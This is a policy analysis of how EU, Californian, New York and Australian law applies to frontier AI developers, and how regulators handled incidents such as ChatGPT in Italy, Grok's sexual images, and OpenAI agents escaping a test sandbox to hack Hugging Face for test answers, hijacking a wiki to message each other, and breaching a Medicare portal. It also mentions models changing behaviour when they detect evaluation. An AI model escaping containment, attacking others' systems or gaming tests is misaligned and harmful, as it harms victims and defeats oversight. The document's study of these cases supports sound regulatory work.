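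A consumer case against Google is one of the better examples. In July 2024, the Italian competition authority began examining how Google asked people for consent to combine their data. The authority coordinated with the European Commission's DMA officials and consulted Italy's communications and data protection authorities. In November 2025, it accepted Google's commitments to explain the consequences of consent more fully and let people limit consent to certain services. The Commission credits its cooperation with the Italian authority for Google's decision to extend the commitments to the whole EU.

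Without that cooperation, Google might have changed its screens only in Italy, or had to change them again to satisfy the Commission. But Google also faced possible penalties under consumer law and the DMA, so cooperation probably explains how widely the changes applied better than why Google agreed to them. It is also uncertain how much the changes helped, and de Streel and Monti were puzzled that nobody required Google to test whether people understood the new screens.

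A binding decision can settle a conflict that guidance leaves open, as it did with smartwatch notifications. Watches made by Apple's rivals need access to an iPhone's notifications, which may contain private messages or medical reminders. The Commission required that access in its March 2025 decision on iPhone features, almost seven months before the draft joint guidelines appeared. Bologa (2026), in *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition*, reports that Apple now forwards notifications to other companies' devices in the EU if the user agrees. Apple's terms forbid those companies to use the contents for advertising, profiling or training AI models, and restrict storage on remote servers. Bologa still wants regulators to inspect the consent screens and data flows that companies use, because guidelines don't guarantee that either competition or privacy will benefit.

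In both cases, an authority already had the power to act against the company. Under general law, no authority could enforce joint guidance on testing frontier models for hacking ability, although responsible developers might follow it anyway.

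## AI-specific laws in operation

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to plan for catastrophic risks. None of the general laws mapped earlier does this. The new laws have had little time to work. California's took effect in January 2026, the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, and New York's will not apply until January 2027.

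### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk.

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) in a model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and by six. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion fragments, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just over the EU's threshold but far below the 10²⁶ used in California and New York. Designation can also cover small models that are unusually capable, and the European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

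A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. The Act then adds four duties to those for ordinary general-purpose models:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it do harm
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack

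The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework saying which risks they would accept, then report on each new model before release. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta refused in 2025, so it must find another way to show that it meets the same legal duties.

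In the earlier example, the developer used its hacking model internally from January to July. Under these rules, the Commission would have known about the model by January, and perhaps before training ended.

It is less clear whether the other duties would have applied during those six months. The Act covers models on the EU market and exempts research, testing and development before that point. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who say this exemption puts testing outside the Act. The Institute for Law & AI reports a different view that a developer planning to sell a model in the EU must follow the rules throughout development, although the AI Office can't enforce them until the model's release. The second view makes better sense of the security duty, because protecting a model's weights after release does little good if someone has already stolen them.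 But even under that view, the duties wouldn't cover a model the developer never intends to sell.

### The AI Office's powers and first steps

The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. During that year, the office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and developers discussed how to assess and reduce risks. The Commission still prefers such talks and reserves its formal powers for when they fall short.

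Those powers are broad on paper. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Officials can have the same access as the developer's staff, and can make the company switch off logging that would reveal what they tested. If the Commission finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission first had to find that Meta was probably dominant. Here it needs to find an apparent breach of the AI Act instead, so the emergency power rests on specific safety duties.

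The Commission had made public use of only one of these powers by early December 2026:

| Power | Public use so far |
| --- | --- |
| Request information | Yes, since 24 August 2026 |
| Evaluate a model | None |
| Require measures to reduce risk | None |
| Impose interim measures | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, though a spokesman raised the possibility in September |
| Fine a developer | None |

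The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its new powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their four additional duties. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The larger group received questions about copyright, and selected developers received questions about security, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The requests are a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)).

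*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases". In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission sent both companies further questions in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

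The Commission opened its first non-compliance cases under the DMA less than three weeks after the duties began to apply, but it had announced none under the AI Act after four months of enforcement. The comparison is a little unfair, because DMA officials had years of antitrust cases to draw on and could observe a gatekeeper's conduct on any phone, whereas the AI Office first has to find out what developers do internally.

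The European Commission's AI Office has limited safety staff. Just over 40 of its more than 140 employees work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, and they can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can alert the office to systemic risks, and it held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*).

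Access and expertise may still not be enough. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, a problem that full access to their weights does not solve. An open letter that Uuk summarises objects that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for computing power. The AI Office can fine a company for misleading answers only if it can identify them.

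The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, compared with 10% of turnover under the DMA. The Commission has no firm deadline for deciding on a fine. Draft rules from October 2026, described in Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (2026), would give the AI Office five years to act in cases against platform and model operators. Each of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a maximum of ten years. A long limitation period prevents companies from escaping a fine through delay, but puts no pressure on officials to decide quickly.

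### A partial hybrid that fell behind schedule

The AI Act already resembles a hybrid regime. It adds AI-specific duties and leaves data protection and competition law in force. The AI Office leads oversight of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products that companies build from models.

A start-up might build a recruitment agent on OpenAI's model and sell it to a French bank. The AI Office supervises the model, a French authority will supervise the agent as a high-risk system, and France's data protection authority already protects the applicants' data. If the agent begins to reject qualified people, the fault could lie in the model, the start-up's instructions or the way the bank uses it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents make it less clear which authority is responsible and can delay intervention.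 The problem is smaller when one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, because the AI Office can supervise both.

The national half of the regime started late, with many governments missing the 2 August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026) show that almost seven months after the deadline, Ireland supported a German suggestion to extend it or postpone legal action against governments that had missed it.

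Technical standards were late too. They turn general requirements, such as adequate human oversight, into steps a company can follow. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 only one of the seven main standards had completed its public consultation.

In July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text, which is dated 8 July, less than four weeks before most of these duties would have applied. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

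The first high-risk duties under the AI Act will apply 6 years and 7 months after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Google Shopping case took just as long to reach its first decision. The delay put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage, since they paid for compliance earlier than their competitors.

The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable faster. Legislators added them after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the AI Office could enforce them 3 years 8 months after that release. This may be partly because they depended on a single EU office instead of 27 governments. The Omnibus did not change their start date.

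The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026. The Commission had already used existing law to address this problem, opening an investigation into X's AI tool Grok under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in January 2026. An investigation is only a first step, and the DSA could not reach a company that sold such a tool outside an online platform. But it gave the Commission a way to act almost eleven months before the AI Act's ban applies.

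### The definition of a serious incident

A regulator can't ask about a danger it has never heard of, so the duty to report serious incidents is one of the most useful in the Act. The Institute for Law & AI argues that its reach depends on one definition, which legislators wrote for AI systems and did not adapt when they added rules for models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

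- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A cyberattack such as the Hugging Face break-in may cause none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines therefore add "serious cybersecurity breaches" to the list. Their examples are cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of a secure environment, including by the model itself. The Institute infers from the second example that the model can be the attacker as well as the target.

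The code of practice takes the same approach and sets reporting deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. The Institute finds the Commission's reading compelling because EU courts interpret a law in light of its purpose, and the purpose here is to keep the regulator informed. A company could argue that it should not be fined for failing to report something outside the written definition. That argument would be strongest for a company that never signed the code.

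The uncertainty may already affect what companies disclose. OpenAI reported July's break-in at Hugging Face but not a May incident in which its agents flooded a software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. The Act also might not cover an incident that involves only internal, unreleased models.

The Institute wants the AI Office to clarify the definition, including whether it covers near misses. It also suggests a safe harbour like the one in aviation, where people who report a problem are protected from sanctions. This would probably increase reporting, but a developer could escape punishment for serious negligence by reporting it promptly. A narrower safe harbour that protected late or incomplete reports, but not the conduct being reported, would avoid this. The Institute itself suggests a softer version, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report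 everything as acting in good faith.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, takes the same approach.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
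| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main publications | Summary of training content | Safety framework, report on each new model | Safety framework, report on each new model |
| Incident deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
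| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A company would not spend $50 million on a precaution just to avoid a $1 million penalty. California's law, SB 53, relies more on publicity than on fines. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own published rules, but the developer is free to write modest ones.

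SB 53 would have helped with the hacking model because it requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every quarter. The office could therefore have known about the model by about April. However, the Institute for Law & AI notes that a developer has to submit only the assessments it chooses to carry out. A company that looked less closely at its internal risks would have less to report.

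Its incident rules cover four narrow categories. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The third category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer can't judge with confidence. An agent that escaped its test environment and attacked another company would often fall outside all four.

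The governor has since ordered officials to recommend changes. The Institute proposes that developers report observable events, such as any cyberattack by a model acting on its own, whether or not anyone was hurt. It would also extend this duty to all of a large developer's models, because future models may become dangerous with fewer than 10²⁶ training operations. The Office of Emergency Services would gain powers to demand records and add new types of incident without new legislation. These changes would bring SB 53 closer to the regulation of companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, and to the EU's broader investigative powers.

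### How the new laws compare

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code, the voluntary commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers would write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks.

They differ more in what they cover. The American bills concentrate on weapons, crime, cyberattacks and usually loss of control, and define catastrophe as many casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, and counts smaller harms. Its rules also cover more models than any of the state laws.

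CSIS sees an emerging consensus, but also finds that the demanding proposals failed while the modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York does. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before passing them, though Illinois kept it. The laws' similarity to industry practice makes them easier to comply with, but also suggests that they have changed the conduct of careful companies less than their adoption might imply. They may still matter for a careless company, or for a careful one that comes under pressure to lower its standards.

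The federal government has tried to stop these laws but has not yet replaced them. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light federal framework that would override existing and future state laws. Congress had not passed one when the CSIS analysis ended in June, and the state laws were still in place in the autumn, when California was considering how to strengthen its own. The Democrats' victory in both chambers in November makes a broad override on the president's terms less likely. Until Congress or the courts settle the matter, developers have to prepare for several similar laws with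 different deadlines.

### Overlaps with other EU laws

In Europe, the AI Act and older digital laws often apply to the same company. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study of these overlaps for the European Parliament's industry committee, found that most of the duties are reasonable on their own but often duplicative, inconsistent or unclear together.

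Risk assessments under the AI Act overlap with those under other EU laws. Some organisations that use high-risk AI must assess its effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act and its effects on privacy under the GDPR. The two assessments differ in scope, procedure and supervisor. Very large platforms may need to assess risks under both the AI Act and the DSA. Incident reports also overlap. If a thief stole a model's weights along with its users' conversations, the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office under the code of practice, and 72 hours to tell a data protection authority under the GDPR. If the developer were also covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, it would have to send a first warning to a national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours.

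These are mostly duplications rather than strict conflicts, because a company can write two assessments or send three reports. The extra work is still a burden, and Graux and colleagues think small companies may suffer more than multinationals. The study concentrates on such burdens because the committee asked about the competitiveness of European industry. Many of them also fall on high-risk systems, so they are weaker evidence against a few extra duties for frontier developers.

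The AI Act already has some rules that coordinate it with other EU laws. A product that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. An organisation can also build its fundamental rights assessment on its existing privacy assessment. In the short term, Graux and colleagues want authorities to issue joint guidance and recognise one another's assessments. They then suggest light amendments to remove duplicate duties and, in the long term, a simpler set of digital laws. They also worry that the AI Office may lack independence and secure funding because it is part of the Commission. By contrast, the Commission does not choose how data protection authorities spend their time.

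### A conflict over sensitive data

The AI Act and the GDPR come closest to contradicting each other over tests for bias. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data. The GDPR forbids the use of sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Developers often can't test for bias without this data.

Suppose a recruitment tool screens 1,000 applicants, 800 from an ethnic majority and 200 from a minority. It shortlists 240 of the majority (30%) and 30 of the minority (15%). Without data on ethnicity, the developer sees only that the tool shortlisted 27% of applicants, which doesn't reveal the gap between the groups. The developer could guess people's ethnicity from their names or postcodes, but wrong guesses would obscure the difference, and the guesses might count as sensitive data.

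The AI Act resolves this by permitting developers to use sensitive data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The developer in the example would have to take these steps:

1. Check whether other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would do the job.
2. If not, replace applicants' names with codes and use strong security.
3. Restrict access to authorised staff and keep the data from other companies.
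4. Delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the permitted storage period ends.
5. Record why the sensitive data was necessary.

The GDPR still applies, so the developer also needs a general legal basis for using the data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems to other AI systems and to models. This would be useful for frontier AI because a bias in one model can spread to every product built on it.

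The permission removes the conflict between the two duties, but authorities could still disagree about what is "strictly necessary". A data protection authority might think that artificial records would have been good enough, while the authority supervising the tool might consider them useless for finding the bias. Judging by the procedure from the German Facebook case, the authorities should consult each other, but a company would be safer getting a joint answer before it collects anything.

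### What European experts expected

Experts foresaw several of these problems before the AI Act came into force. In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, a survey that questions experts over several rounds to bring out disagreements as well as consensus (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 people and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second, from 29 different experts in total. The second round focused on practical policies, and the panel did not see the first round's full results.

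When asked what would keep EU regulation effective as AI changed, 84% of respondents rated sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities as important, more than for any other factor. Fewer rated a technology-neutral definition of AI (61%) or regulatory sandboxes (50%) as important. Respondents also warned that differences between the AI Act and laws such as the GDPR and DSA could lead to "competence battles" between their enforcers. They disagreed on whether the AI Office would become a powerful enforcer.

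These percentages come from a small panel. Only eighteen experts answered the question about resources, so 84% is about fifteen people. Most of the panel were academics, policymakers or think-tank staff, and industry supplied only two responses in the first round and one in the second. Company lawyers might have ranked clearer rules above better-funded regulators. Still, the national authorities' delays and the AI safety unit's small size support the panel's concern about resources.

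The experts leaned towards updating existing laws in fields such as health and transport rather than writing more AI-specific ones, although agreement was weak. But 80% opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice for general-purpose models. The EU's safety rules for those models now depend heavily on such a code.

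## How regulators responded to frontier AI incidents

When an AI system causes harm, authorities must respond with the laws in force at the time, so incidents test old and new laws under the same conditions. For each incident, the useful questions are who learned of it and when, which law an authority used, what the authority ordered, and how long that took.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power in the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected to the leak, but it also saw no legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data, and it noted that the service made false statements about people and did not check users' ages.

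OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and on 28 April OpenAI restored the service with a fuller privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. The Garante could act quickly partly because OpenAI had no EU office at the time, so no other country's regulator had the lead role that Ireland's regulator has for Meta. OpenAI has had an Irish base since February 2024, and Ireland's regulator now has the lead role for it too.

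Other countries had similar doubts about ChatGPT, so in April 2023 the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate their inquiries. The task force took 13 months to publish a report, which gave only preliminary views and did not decide whether OpenAI had a valid legal ground for training.

The Garante's ordinary procedure was slow too. In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, in the first full court review. The emergency order had produced most of the practical changes within six weeks of the leak.

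### Grok's sexual images

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking its AI tool, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Grok posted the results publicly, so regulators learned about them at the same time as everyone else. Authorities in several countries soon acted under different laws:

| Authority | Type of law | Action in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
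| Ofcom, Britain | Online safety | Opened an investigation on 12 January |
| California attorney general | Sexual deepfakes, unfair competition | Opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded that xAI stop two days later |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Told X to preserve documents on 8 January and opened an investigation on 26 January |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Searched X's offices on 3 February |
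| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain | Data protection | Opened an investigation on 3 February |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | GDPR | Opened an inquiry on 17 February |
| Amsterdam District Court | Civil law | Ordered a stop to such images in the Netherlands on 26 March |

Most of these steps only opened an inquiry. X changed Grok before any European or American authority reached a decision. It limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced five days later that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok entirely by then. Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images of real people from Grok in early February. The Dutch order went further and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, but it came from a lawsuit by Offlimits, a group that helps victims of online abuse, not from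 a regulator.

The scandal exposed two weaknesses in British law. The first was a gap in Ofcom's safety powers. Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but the Online Safety Act did not cover every chatbot, and Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of images in the separate Grok app. The government promised legislation to close the gap. The second weakness was a delay, which was easier to fix. In 2025, Parliament made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until 6 February 2026.

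The rush of cases fits Buzbee's prediction that a crisis sets off bursts of activity in fields that regulators share. The authorities were examining different questions, so there was no obvious conflict. The Commission, for example, examined whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to its network, while the Irish authority examined whether X could lawfully use people's photographs in this way. Conflict could arise later if both impose fines, because EU law would then require them to have coordinated.

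### Export controls against Anthropic

The June 2026 export order against Anthropic, which took effect immediately, is the clearest case of an old law quickly changing a frontier developer's conduct. A safety regulator would need to act about as quickly when a model had just been found to be dangerous.

But the case is evidence of little beyond speed. The order and its reasons are unpublished, so outsiders can't judge whether the risk justified the restriction or whether Anthropic reduced the risk before access resumed. Miller (2026) reports in *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws* that panelists at a technology policy conference that August described the administration as using export controls to pressure AI companies, while state attorneys general relied on privacy and consumer law. A developer under such pressure may do what officials want even if a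 court would have struck down the order.

### Who found out about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents built on the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, dates the attack to 11–13 July and reports that the FBI became involved.

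Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack first. It stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. The agents had opened five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no other effect on the models and datasets it hosts for customers.

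Hacking is a crime, but the case supports the earlier doubt about intent. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who thinks the same attack by a foreign state would probably have led to an indictment or sanctions. But Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

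California's new law for frontier developers, SB 53, did not help the state learn of the breach. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Lawyers disagree about whether the law's exclusion for safety evaluations is part of the reason. KQED reads it as covering evaluations like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that it covers only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour in question, and OpenAI was not trying to make its agents attack a real company. The law also requires a reportable incident to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which they find harder to argue here. They find it similarly doubtful whether the breach was reportable under New York's and Illinois's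 laws, which use an identical definition.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed, would have covered the breach. It might not have, because it also required an incident to have increased the risk of very serious harm. The bill's independent audits might have mattered more, since auditors could have examined OpenAI's test environment before the agents left it.

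Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's own reports and from outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI gave these researchers access to records from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or investigation had worked. They could therefore say much more about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI should have prevented it, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

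OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, later asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's, and that none of the incidents triggered SB 53.

### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The EU's newer law, the AI Act, did somewhat better. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026, in Lawfare) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German think tank cep, finds no clear duty to report, because the model was unreleased and the Act's research exemption would apply. That argument may cover only part of the breach, because OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release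 model". The case for the exemption would be weaker for Sol if it was already on the EU market.

In one of two other incidents from the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not give the date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without the date, nobody outside can tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay". OpenAI had not formally reported the other incident, at the software registry RubyGems, but the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

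The AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, Euronews reported on 14 October. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Here the new law had an advantage over voluntary disclosure, because officials can demand a better answer if the first is inadequate. But three months after the attacks, the AI Office had only asked questions.

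### California's lawsuit

American states relied on general law. A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena over what its attorney general called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

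Bonta brought the case under two old laws, which appear on the first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Neither mentions AI:

- The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite its name, it works largely as a consumer law.
- Section 3494 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1872, lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights a community shares. Cities have used nuisance law against polluted water and blocked roads.

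A breach of a newer law such as SB 53 could still support the claim, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The two duties are not identical, since an internal policy may never appear in a published framework.

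The fraud argument is the more conventional part of the case, because consumer law has dealt with false assurances for decades. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experiments under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI's strongest defense may be that it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years, but Bonta cites those warnings as evidence that the company knew the danger.

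The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Under the existing laws compared earlier, no authority could require precautions for the internal use of a dangerous model. If a judge accepts that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, the state could get an order requiring them. That would narrow this gap, but only for OpenAI and only after its agents had attacked someone. A judge without a technical staff would also have to decide what a secure test environment looks like.

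Nuisance cases can take many years. California counties and cities used the same law against makers of lead paint in a case that began in 2000. They won at trial in 2014 and settled in 2019. Suing quickly may therefore not bring a quick remedy, although a judge can order temporary measures well before the final judgment.

The financial penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Each violation carries a $2,500 penalty per defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both entities, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged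 practices.

The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 did not. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta still complains that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. But an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the office, and that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

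Four advocacy groups had filed a broader lawsuit on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) targets Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It mentions incidents such as a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs have a harder task than Bonta, because since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Most people could not show this for a loss of control inside an AI company.

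These lawsuits could discourage reporting. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents became part of the case against it, and another developer's lawyers might decide it is safer not to look for such incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that share more attract more scrutiny than those that share less. A legal duty on every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena also want authorities to share what they learn, and criticise state laws that restrict sharing reports on internal use. The EU allows the AI Office to exchange confidential information with foreign authorities if they first sign an agreement.

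### The Medicare breach and Australia's change of course

Australia had chosen to rely on existing law. In 2024 its government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them in favour of current laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise those regulators.

Six months later, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some data that was not public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which the government later released to parliament, show how slowly the news travelled. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

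| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

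OpenAI caused most of the delay. It found the incident only by reviewing billions of test and training runs, then waited another 29 days before telling the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long, ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

Existing Australian law gave OpenAI little reason to report the incident quickly. Data breach rules require organisations to notify people when a breach of the personal information they hold is likely to cause serious harm. The portal belonged to Services Australia, not OpenAI, and apparently leaked no personal information. An AI law with the EU code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have required a report by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI sent its email. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days it took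 OpenAI to notice the incident. That would take a duty to monitor agents during tests.

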